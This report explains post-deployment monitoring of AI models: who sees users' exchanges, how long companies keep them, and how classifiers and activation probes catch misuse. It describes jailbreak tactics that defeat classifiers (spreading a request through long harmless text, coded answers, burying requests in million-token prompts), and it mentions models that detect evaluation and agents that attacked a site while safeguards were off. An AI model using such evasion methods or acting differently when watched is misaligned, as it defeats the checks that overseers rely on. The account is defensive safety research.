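# Continuous monitoring of AI models after release: what it records, how it works and whom it watches

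## What monitoring after release is, and who can see what

Post-deployment monitoring is the ongoing collection and analysis of data on an AI model's use, behaviour and effects after its release. AI companies, the businesses that buy from them, academic researchers and, to a small extent, governments each do some of it. They look for people who use a model to do harm, for faults that earlier testing missed, and for effects on work or public services that no single user would notice. What each can find depends on the data it has access to.

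### One request and the parties behind it

Suppose a driver asks the chat assistant on her insurer's website whether her policy covers a cracked windscreen. The assistant uses Claude, a model the insurer rents through Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock is a service on which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs models from many companies. Anthropic, the company that trains Claude, is the developer. The insurer, which builds the model into a service that others use, is the deployer. AWS, which runs the model on its machines, is the host. The driver's prompt and the model's response together make one exchange.

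The driver sees only her own exchange. The insurer can log every exchange on its site, and it knows who she is, what policy she holds and whether her claim later succeeds. No other company in the chain can easily check the answer against the outcome.

AWS handles the text too. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that hosts receive and process such data even though users and application builders often expect privacy from them. AWS's terms in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as of June 2026, say the company may run classifiers on a model's inputs and outputs. A classifier is a program, often a smaller AI model, that sorts exchanges into permitted and suspect. It flags an exchange or account that needs further attention. After a flag, AWS may write to the insurer to ask how it uses the service,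 and may suspend the insurer's access if it gets no answer. The letter goes to the address on the insurer's account, so the driver would not hear about it.

Of the three companies, Anthropic sees the least, although it made the model. AWS's *Data protection* explains why. AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that only its Bedrock team operates, and developers cannot enter those accounts to read logs, prompts or responses. AWS may pass classifier metrics to the developer, but not the text that was classified. Governments ordinarily see none of the exchange unless a company reports it, voluntarily or because the law requires it.

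Some models come with stricter terms. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list current in late November 2026, names the models that the company thinks create elevated risk if people misuse them, including Claude Fable 5.2. By default, Anthropic requires that exchanges with these models be stored for a limited period. Its reason is that some misuse shows only across many requests. The rule applies on every cloud platform. According to AWS's *Data retention*, on Bedrock AWS stores the exchanges itself and sends Anthropic no content, but AWS's own reviewers may read them because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Bedrock will refuse the insurer's requests to Fable 5.2 unless the insurer first agrees to this. AWS keeps nothing if the insurer uses the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

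Some business customers can get an exemption called zero data retention (ZDR), under which the developer does not keep prompts and responses after processing them. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under ZDR. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) describes a newer plan to put the stored data in cloud space that the customer controls.

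AWS's rules on keeping and sharing Bedrock exchanges changed between June and November 2026, so a deployer that tells its customers who can read their words has to keep checking the rules. In June AWS still had a setting that let Bedrock share exchanges with developers, and certain models required it. InfoQ (2026) reported that Fable 5 had been on Bedrock for only three days when AWS announced, on 12 June, that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw the model, citing a US export-control directive. In August AWS was keeping all traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1, but for most OpenAI models it kept only the exchanges that a classifier had flagged. By November AWS had marked the sharing option as a legacy setting and stated that it shared no content with developers.

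Bedrock is only one arrangement. The table follows a scheme by Stein and colleagues, with one row for open-weight models. Developers publish the parameters of these models, so anyone can run them without the developer seeing how they use them.

| How the model reaches the user | Example | Who receives the text |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs its own application | ChatGPT | OpenAI, as developer, host and deployer at once |
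| A deployer rents the model from its developer | Duolingo Max, a language-learning service, on GPT-4 | Duolingo and OpenAI |
| A deployer rents the model from a cloud host | Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | The deployer and AWS, but not Anthropic |
| Someone runs an open-weight model on private hardware | Llama 3 on a company's own server | Whoever runs it |

Information about how a released model is used is rarely brought together. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describe developers that lack data on how people use their models, and application makers that have the data but may be unable to share it because of privacy or competition. They add that without an agreed division of duties, each organisation can easily say that another is responsible.

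### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

Developers now commonly test a model before they release it. These tests are useful, but *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons to keep measuring after release. The tests take place mostly in controlled settings, and a model can respond differently to the same input on two occasions. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use.

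A larger difficulty is that nobody can list all of a model's uses in advance. Recruiters, for example, now sift job applications with general-purpose models. If many employers rely on the same model and it marks down certain names, the same applicants may lose out at all of them, a danger that Stein and colleagues raise. A test of the model could reveal the bias, but not how many recruiters use the model, and a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection.

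Models also gain tools. The insurer might start with an assistant that answers questions and later let it open claims and approve payments. It would then be running an agent, an AI model in a loop that uses tools and takes actions over many steps. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, note that a system's performance may change once someone connects it to a web browser or even a calculator, and that it is hard to foresee what will happen when two AI systems interact. Suppliers also release new versions, so the insurer's earlier test results may describe a model it no longer uses. Participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report complained of having to adapt to rapid releases that added new features to products they had already checked.

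Some harms arise only when people use a model in the real world, such as a court coming to rely on it too heavily. Exam questions can measure what a model knows, but they cannot detect these harms.

Software engineers reached a similar conclusion about ordinary programs. By 2008 they were building automated quality checks into every stage of a product, from writing the code to running it, and they later did the same for older kinds of machine learning. Rao and colleagues judge that these tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI needs. The insurer's assistant, for example, can be online, fast and free of error messages while giving drivers wrong information about windscreens.

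A weakness of monitoring is that it often helps only after something has gone wrong. This is tolerable when the company can correct or withdraw the model, but it may not be able to do so with open-weight models, which one workshop participant called "impossible to retract".

### What to watch, and for what purpose

"Monitoring" can mean watching a model's behaviour, its training data or its use. Monitoring behaviour means checking what the model answers, which tools it calls and whether it drifts from what its developer intended. Training data can contain the cause of a fault that appears much later. Monitoring use means watching people and what they ask for, and most of the dispute over privacy is about this.

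Each purpose also requires different data. Catching misuse, a person's use of a model to do harm, requires the text of exchanges and a link to the account that sent them, often over weeks. No other purpose requires as much data about individuals. Even a full record leaves the user's intent, the decisive fact, uncertain, since a locksmith and a burglar may type the same question. Rao and colleagues cite this as an acknowledged limit of Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing usage, which cannot establish for certain why a user made a request.

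An investigator can often find faults in a model without knowing the user's name. She needs the model's version, its instructions, the actions it took and, above all, a correct answer to compare with. Rao and colleagues quote research finding that these correct answers, called labels, often come late for live data, cost a lot or never arrive. The insurer may discover a wrong answer only when a claim fails. Training data can matter just as much. In one exercise that Rao and colleagues recount, teams tried to uncover an objective hidden in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of its training data, and the team without access failed. One exercise is weak evidence, but it suggests that an outside monitor who sees only a model's replies is at a real disadvantage.

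Analysts measuring the models' effects on society need totals showing how many people use the models, in which trades and regions, and for what, but they have little need for users' names. They have to combine those totals with other data, such as employment statistics, because they cannot tell from conversations alone what happened to anyone's job.

One log therefore cannot serve every purpose equally well. A company that removes identities from its logs can still study broad trends and probably find many faults, but it loses the information a misuse investigator most wants.

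### What governments could ask for

Stein and colleagues argue for a larger government role. They sort the information into three kinds. Model integration and usage information shows which applications and industries rely on which models, and hosts usually hold it. Application usage information shows what people do with a given product, and its maker usually holds it. Incident and impact information covers accidents, near misses and wider effects, and often has to come from observation outside the companies. They want governments to connect all three, so that a regulator who learns of a harm can trace it to a kind of use and then identify a remedy. They call this "interconnected" monitoring and list data points governments could start with.

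| Data to request | What it would help a government do | Model in another industry |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total volume of requests | Track how common an application is and how fast it grows | The EU's Digital Services Act, with its threshold of 45 million active EU users |
| Use by industry | Spot over-reliance or market concentration in critical sectors | US Census Bureau surveys of businesses |
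| Use by region | Compare AI use with economic outcomes | Regional measurement for digital-inclusion policy |
| Host downtime | Limit the harm from outages | The UK Financial Conduct Authority's checks on payment firms' up-time |
| Purpose of requests, such as CV screening or therapy | Decide where to regulate first | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) monitoring of drug use |
| Extent of tool use, such as web access | Judge how far AI could act on its own | None: the item is specific to AI |
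| Anonymised chat logs, with users' consent | Support research on over-reliance, flattery by models and failed safeguards | Anonymised payment data that the UK's Office for National Statistics receives |
| Misuse statistics, such as declined requests and closed accounts | Gauge the scale of misuse and whether safeguards work | Digital Services Act reports on content moderation |
| Incident reports | Prevent repeated failures and respond to crises | Incident reporting in several regulated industries |

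The paper acknowledges several drawbacks. Figures by industry or region could show competitors gaps in the market. Users who know that researchers will read their chats are not a fair sample of all users. A company that must publish how much misuse it finds has a reason to find less, and detailed misuse figures could also help attackers. A regulator would therefore need some independent check on the counts, since a low number might only reflect a weak search.

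The case relies on comparisons with other fields, since no government had tried the full scheme on AI. Results in those fields are encouraging but mixed. The FDA combines population data with reports from individual doctors, and can add a warning label or take a drug off the market. Incident reporting in hospitals works best where standard corrective action follows. Transport accident investigations have sharply cut deaths, though only in high-income countries. In each case, the data helped where someone had the power and means to act on them.

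The comparison also weakens as the data become more personal. A chat log can contain a diagnosis or a political opinion, which is more personal than the spending amounts in payment records. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's conversations with AI limits political freedom, and they mention arguments for monitoring usage only at businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. Most rows of the table don't require anyone to read a conversation, so it would be sensible to begin with those.

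Companies had volunteered little of this information by 2025. Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers collect some information on the effects of their models but generally do not share it, even in aggregate. They single out Anthropic's published usage studies as an early example to build on.

### What practitioners told NIST

The fullest survey of the field's problems is a report by Rao and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 experts from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, industry and civil society, and one with 157 participants. The staff also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks and passages from the papers by theme.

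They arrived at six categories. For the insurer's assistant, functionality monitoring checks whether it still answers correctly, and operational monitoring checks whether the service stays up. Human factors monitoring covers how customers deal with it, including whether they can understand what it does. Security monitoring covers attacks and misuse. Compliance monitoring checks the assistant against laws, standards and terms of use. Large-scale impacts monitoring covers wide downstream effects but excludes general economic trends and the spread of AI, which makes their idea of monitoring narrower than the one Stein and colleagues use.

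All six lack trusted standards. Participants said it was often unclear what to measure, which tools to trust, or what to do after finding an anomaly. They did not know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and the existing incident databases each use their own criteria. They also described poor visibility. A business may not know what an outside application does with its data, or that its employees are putting work questions to a chatbot through personal accounts, where the employer's logs will not record the exchanges.

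Other problems are specific to particular categories. Workshop participants said that many organisations do not monitor for breaches of their terms of service, even where customers can retrain a model to produce abuse material. Security teams lack good ways to detect a model that behaves well only when it is being observed. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, which the authors see as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

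The report records what practitioners believed and what papers argued, but it does not measure how often monitoring fails. Its literature review stops at June 2025, before Anthropic and AWS changed their data terms in 2026. Some of the basic questions it lists still apply. Participants asked more than once who should do the monitoring and who could act on what it found.

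## What is recorded and how long it is kept

A company can monitor only what it still has on file. When the driver on the insurer's website asks about her windscreen, the company records her question and the answer, along with the time, a network address, a charge to the insurer's account and often a classifier's score. It keeps these items for different lengths of time, and may delete her words long before it deletes the score.

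### The data, field by field

| Field | What it can reveal about misuse | What it can reveal about an innocent person |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | What the user wanted and whether the model supplied it | An illness, a debt, a quarrel at home, an employer's plans |
| Files and images | Stolen documents, malicious code, abuse images | Faces, scans and letters, often of people who never used the service |
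| Tool calls (the commands a model sends to other software) | Which systems an agent tried to enter, and in what order | The contents of a mailbox, a calendar or a company's code |
| Account and payment data | One card behind several accounts, or a banned user who has come back | Name, phone number and employer |
| Network and device metadata | One operator behind many accounts, or a stolen password in use from an unusual place | Roughly where she lives and works, and when she is awake |
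| Classifier outputs | A run of suspicious requests, even after the text has gone | A mark of suspicion, possibly mistaken |

Most of these signs are weak evidence on their own. Five accounts that share a payment card may belong to a fraudster or a family, and an office of 300 people may share one network address. Investigators learn more by combining fields, but doing so also exposes people, for example by linking a message about chest pains to an account name.

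When companies offer to keep less data, they usually reduce only the text they keep. OpenAI uses the term "system data" for account details, billing, usage statistics and support requests that contain no customer content. Its special arrangements for business customers apply to content, so it still keeps the system data. If a customer pays to have its content stored in Europe, OpenAI may still store the system data elsewhere.

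Some of what a business sends to a model may not be treated as content. For example, some businesses send a template that fixes the format of the model's answers, with headings such as "policy number" and "date of damage". OpenAI counts that template as system data. Anthropic stores it separately from the messages, and its *API and data retention*, a guide for developers current in early December 2026, tells healthcare customers to keep patients' details out of the template because it lacks the protection that messages get.

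### OpenAI's rules for business customers

The insurer could have built its assistant on one of OpenAI's models through the company's API, which lets other firms' software send requests to a model. As of late November 2026, OpenAI stores two kinds of data from the API. Abuse-monitoring logs help it enforce its rules, and "application state" is whatever data a product feature needs to save to work.

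By default, OpenAI logs nearly all use of its API and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. They may contain prompts, responses and metadata derived from them, such as classifier outputs. OpenAI may keep logs longer if the law requires it, or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or anyone else from harm. It does not state a maximum for those cases.

How long application state is kept varies far more. Saved conversations and uploaded files remain until the customer deletes them, while transcribing speech leaves no content in application state or the monitoring logs. If the driver left a voice message, OpenAI would keep no content from the transcription, but once the insurer passed the text to a chat model, the text would stay in the monitoring logs for up to 30 days.

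Customers that want OpenAI to keep less of their data need its approval, and can then choose between two arrangements. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI leaves prompts and responses out of the logs, but all features keep working, including those that store data. Under Zero Data Retention (ZDR), OpenAI leaves the same content out of the logs and also ignores the setting that customers' software uses to save an exchange. An assistant that resumes earlier conversations from OpenAI's servers would lose that ability, or would have to use a feature that ZDR does not cover.

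Either way, the customer becomes responsible for making sure its own users follow OpenAI's policies and for any reporting the law requires. Many organisations never check for such breaches, according to participants in the NIST workshops, so once the duty moves to the customer, there may be no one checking.

OpenAI can also declare particular models ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for a particular customer. It calls this Safety Retention and may impose it, with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then store exchanges that its classifiers mark as possible violations of any usage policy, not only those involving severe risk, and its staff may read them. Exchanges that are not flagged stay under the old terms.

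OpenAI scans every customer's images and files for child sexual abuse material as they arrive. If the classifier detects a possible case, the company keeps the image for manual review, even under zero data retention (ZDR). Few people would object to the purpose, but a classifier's mistake can occasionally expose a private picture to a stranger, such as one a parent took of a child's rash for a medical app.

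### What zero data retention leaves out

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* stated in June 2026 that the company deletes API customers' prompts and responses within 30 days, unless the customer controls longer storage, the two have agreed otherwise, or Anthropic needs the data to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. By December, its guide for developers described a stricter default, in which Anthropic retains conversation content only with Covered Models, though the guide still referred readers to the commercial policy for standard periods. A customer that wants certainty should have the retention period written into its contract.

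Under ZDR, Anthropic promises not to store prompts or responses once it has returned the answer. But ZDR covers only certain features, and a business with several organisations under one account has to arrange it for each. Anthropic keeps large batches of requests, which it processes in the background, for 29 days, and may keep data from the containers in which Claude runs code for up to 30. Files that a customer uploads for repeated use have to stay available, so they remain until the customer deletes them or they expire, even under a ZDR agreement, according to Anthropic's help pages.

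An engineer can unknowingly use a feature that the ZDR agreement does not cover. Anthropic warns ZDR customers not to rely on the API to block such features. The request succeeds, and the feature's own retention rule applies to the data. For example, newer versions of Claude's tool for reading web pages filter results by running code, which ZDR does not cover, so a customer that upgrades has to turn the filtering off to stay within the agreement. The website that Claude visits may also keep its own record of the request.

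In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) advises buyers to ask what happens to logs, metadata and safety signals as well as prompts, and who holds the encryption keys. This is sound advice, especially for agents, because an agent working across a firm's mail, code and finance systems can put more of the firm's information into logs in an afternoon than the firm's customer-service chats would in a week.

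Employers may be able to see records of their employees' work with Claude through Anthropic's Compliance API. Transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines, in Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool) and a companion app called Cowork, are kept for six years by default, unless the organisation has set a different limit. The API does not capture local sessions under zero data retention (ZDR). Sessions that run in the cloud have no default retention period.

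### Chats on consumer accounts

Neither company offers ZDR for personal accounts, even paid ones. Anthropic excludes all its consumer plans, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) lists ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans as outside OpenAI's ZDR controls.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets out the company's rules for consumers as of July 2026. When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from her history immediately and from the company's storage within 30 days. If she has allowed Anthropic to use her chats to improve its models, it may keep them, without her identity, for up to five years. If she gives feedback by clicking the thumbs-down button, Anthropic may also keep the associated data for five years.

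Flagging a chat greatly changes how long its records are kept. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a breach of the usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Anthropic may therefore hold a score for as much as five years after deleting the text. This may help it recognise persistent offenders, but if the classifier flagged someone by mistake, neither that person nor the company can then check the text to show the error.

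OpenAI's rule for ChatGPT in 2025 was similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI removed a deleted chat from the user's account immediately and from its own systems within 30 days, unless it had already separated the chat from the user's identity or had a security or legal reason to keep it. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's new safeguards for businesses did not change consumers' existing settings.

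In 2025 Google's Gemini apps kept chats for longer, deleting them after 18 months by default, and users could choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. If users turned off activity saving, Google still kept their chats for up to 72 hours. Once human reviewers had read a chat, Google kept a copy for up to three years, detached from the user's account, even if the user deleted the original. Google selected chats for review partly to improve its products, so it could keep a chat for up to three years even if the user had done nothing suspicious.

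At all three companies, the delete button removes the user's own access first and most reliably. The company may still hold data that was flagged or reviewed, and the user may never learn of the flag or review.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners only and Claude Fable 5 to customers generally. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model with extra safeguards. Anthropic named both as its first Covered Models. Its terms that day required every prompt and response to be stored for at least 30 days, then deleted automatically unless a safety investigation or the law required keeping them longer. A business with zero data retention (ZDR) could keep that arrangement only by staying on older models.

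The rule mainly affected businesses that had negotiated zero data retention (ZDR). Little changed for everyone else. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* points out that the company already stored chats from its consumer plans. If a business with ZDR sent a request to Fable 5 without changing its settings, the API returned an error. The business could open one workspace with 30-day storage for Fable 5 and keep its other workspaces under ZDR.

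Anthropic argues that a single exchange may not be enough to reveal misuse. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a request in the hope that one gets through, and espionage or extortion campaigns may be detectable only when classifiers can examine many requests together. In September Anthropic added the example of someone who uses a bank's stolen login to reach Claude. The intruder looks like the bank, and Anthropic can spot them only by comparing the new traffic with the account's normal traffic.

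OpenAI described the same difficulty. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave Axios the example of a person who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that odd activity is much easier to detect over "hours or days of behaviour", according to The Stack. The two companies therefore agreed that a monitor needs some data from earlier activity, but it is less clear how long that data must be kept. Douglas's remark supports keeping it for days more obviously than for 30 days, and neither Anthropic's explanation in June nor its announcement in September gives a count of attacks that only the stored data revealed. The reasoning for storing data is good, but outsiders cannot judge how much safety the full month adds.

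The retention terms drew immediate objections. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on 10 June that Microsoft had begun limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms. The concern extended beyond the 30-day retention period, because Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* describes a fear that such content could expose customer data and corporate details to a rival during an investigation. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of AI reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

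Anthropic said that by default none of its staff can read the stored conversations. It said a small group of approved reviewers can do so only through a controlled route, for example after a conversation is flagged, and that every access is recorded in a log the reviewers cannot alter. For many regulated firms, these limits did not solve the problem. When a bank adds a company to those that store its data, it has to tell its customers and rewrite contracts, however well that company behaves. Lawyers and drug makers also work under rules about who may see certain material.

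The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to store personal data if it has a legal basis and keeps the data no longer than its purpose requires. Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates the regulation is therefore too strong as a general statement. But 30-day storage obliged European firms to justify it on these grounds for a new vendor and document the justification, and some evidently preferred not to.

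Who holds the data also depends on where a customer buys the model. AWS holds the data for models bought through Bedrock. Microsoft tells customers of Copilot, its office assistant, that when a model such as Fable 5 requires retention, the model's provider controls how the data are stored, and that processing may take place outside the customer's region.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the policy would lose it business because customers used to zero data retention would dislike it, and that the damage could be worse if competitors did not follow. Competitors did not follow, and on 19 August OpenAI said it was testing Private Safety Processing, a way to look for patterns across requests while preserving zero data retention.

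Anthropic responded on 1 September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its plan for storage under the customer's control. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 under zero data retention (ZDR), and Anthropic later extended this to Fable 5.2. The exemption is temporary and covers only a customer's own internal applications, although some companies that build products on Claude may pass it on to their business customers. Real-time classifiers and the usage policy still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption.

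Anthropic had called 30-day retention essential, but within three months it was willing to exempt some customers using the same models. The two positions can be reconciled, because a known company using Claude for its own staff presents less risk than an anonymous buyer. But a known company's credentials can also be stolen, and stolen credentials were one of Anthropic's examples. Anthropic seems to have accepted somewhat weaker detection for a few months to keep customers.

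The 30-day rule still applied in late November, although several reports had treated the September announcement as its end and Willing's headline wrongly used the verb "drops". Anthropic's help page at the time listed 30 days as the default minimum for every Covered Model, including Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which joined the list on 9 November. Metz wrote in Bloomberg that month, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, that businesses must still retain their exchanges with these models for 30 days but may now do so on their own cloud services.

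In early December, Anthropic still required 30-day retention by default wherever it offers Covered Models, and it allowed the older form of zero data retention (ZDR) for them only with its express authorisation. The other exception is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Anthropic also calls this a form of ZDR, which explains much of the confusion about what is stored. In its tables for that arrangement, "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic, while the data remain on the customer's own storage.

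### When a court stops the deletion

Nearly every retention period above has an exception for legal duties. In 2025, that exception applied to a very large number of ordinary users because of a lawsuit that did not involve them.

The *New York Times* had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT produced. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans and to API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). If a person deleted a ChatGPT conversation that June, expecting it to be gone within 30 days, it disappeared from her view but OpenAI kept it.

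OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. In October, after the parties reached an agreement, Judge Wang ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September 2025, and the company returned to its normal deletion schedule. It still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving data from accounts that the newspaper had singled out. In November Judge Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

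The order did not affect customers with ZDR because, as OpenAI said, it had never had their data. For a business that fears litigation, this is the strongest argument for ZDR. Exchanges with a Covered Model that are stored for 30 days may be kept longer, because a court can order the company that holds them not to delete them.

Storing logs under the customer's control might change who receives such an order. A bank, for example, may keep logs in its own cloud account while the AI company's software scans them. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had addressed by early September 2026 whether a court could reach those logs in a lawsuit against the AI company.

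## Checking each exchange automatically

Most automated checks run while the user is waiting for an answer, so they work even when a company keeps no record of the exchange. They have to pick out the few dangerous requests from a huge number of harmless ones, some of which look dangerous.

### One question and its checks

Suppose a microbiologist at a food-safety laboratory asks Claude Fable 5.2 how to test a tin of beans for botulinum toxin. Her reason is ordinary, but the toxin is also a potential weapon. Companies check exchanges in different ways, and the sequence below combines several of them.

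An input classifier examines her question before the model answers. It scores how likely the text is to break the company's rules, and if the score passes a set threshold, the system can stop without answering.

If the question gets through, the model may still decline to answer, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. This training is weak against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Claude model without classifiers refused only 14% of a large set of jailbreaks.

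While the model writes, a probe can monitor its internal workings. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that turns those numbers into a score. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight learned from examples, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

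Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

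An output classifier checks the model's answer. Anthropic's 2025 version updated its score at every token, so the system could cut off an answer mid-sentence.

After flagging an exchange, the system may block the answer, send the question to a weaker model, or let the answer through and log the flag. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable 5.2's classifiers block a request, Anthropic supplies an answer from Opus 4.8 if the subject is cybersecurity and from Opus 5 if it is biology. The microbiologist may therefore get her answer from Opus 5.

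Anthropic also runs a check that logs safety ratings but does not block anything. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that since June 2026 Claude has rated conversations immediately after answering. The rating, which users do not see, can include the type of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused.

OpenAI uses similar layers: trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and a later search for abuse that does not delay the answer. With GPT-5.6 it added "activation classifiers", another name for probes.

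These checks don't help if they are turned off. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test for which OpenAI had disabled its usual safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes the company as saying it believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that those safeguards would have prevented the attack.

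### How a written policy becomes a classifier

A classifier learns from examples, but a company has few real conversations about building weapons to train it on. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model write the examples instead.

They began with a plain-language policy, which they call a constitution. It lists what to allow as well as what to block. For chemical weapons, the classifier should allow explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines, but block help with buying restricted chemicals, purifying them or making them in larger amounts.

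A model without safety training then wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers made more examples by translating these, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. They added harmless text from contractors rather than from customers' chats, then trained a language model on the whole collection to tell harmful text from harmless text.

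When a new danger appears, staff can edit the policy and generate new examples. The list of permitted subjects also matters, because without it the classifier refuses too many harmless requests. One weakness is that the generated examples don't cover everything real users ask. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training on data closer to real traffic might improve the classifier.

The 2025 paper describes tests of two versions of the system. To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most forbidden questions in a field, and offered up to $15,000 for one. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on this, and nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model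 would give. One apparent success resulted from a software error that released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests for general use, so the researchers built a more practical version. It refused over 95% of a set of jailbreaks, most of which the model alone had failed to refuse. It also raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But these results come from automated tests, and the 3,000 hours of human attacks on the prototype are only weak evidence of how well the newer version would have held up.

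### A cheap check for everything and a costly one for the rest

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, began their 2026 work by attacking the older design. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a request through a long harmless text. Others had the model answer in coded language that made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. Either trick could fool a classifier that saw only the prompt or only the answer.

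Such disguises also worsen the answers an attacker gets. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap between the two scores suggests that someone could find a disguise that worsens the answers less.

The researchers' solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. It cost 50% more to run than the pair of classifiers it replaced, so they split the work into two stages. A check that costs little to run screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger classifier. This first check can raise many false alarms, because a flag leads only to a closer look.

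In the final version, a probe screens traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

| Anthropic's system | Computing cost, with the older design at 100 | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
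| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious jailbreak here is one that produced detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The counts are too small to show which of the three newer systems is the most robust, but the cost saving is much clearer.

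The paper contrasts the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. But when Anthropic ran the older design for this comparison, it refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement did not depend on probes. The 0.05% comes from a month-long trial that began on 1 December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the scores. That figure includes requests the system would have been right to refuse.

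People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version and found no universal jailbreak. That is encouraging, but the same kind of test had missed universal jailbreaks in the version with two classifiers. Testers in Anthropic's bounty programme found none, but experts outside the programme later found some, with much effort and automated tools.

Anthropic now uses the two-stage design with its commercial models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a probe that screens all traffic for cyber misuse and a language-model classifier that examines what the probe flags. Anthropic weighted the training examples towards long agent tasks, since these could enable widespread abuse.

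### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind had a different problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its model Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and a harmful request may take up only a few lines. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple probe, which averages its score over the whole prompt, missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts because the harmless text outweighed the harmful lines in the average.

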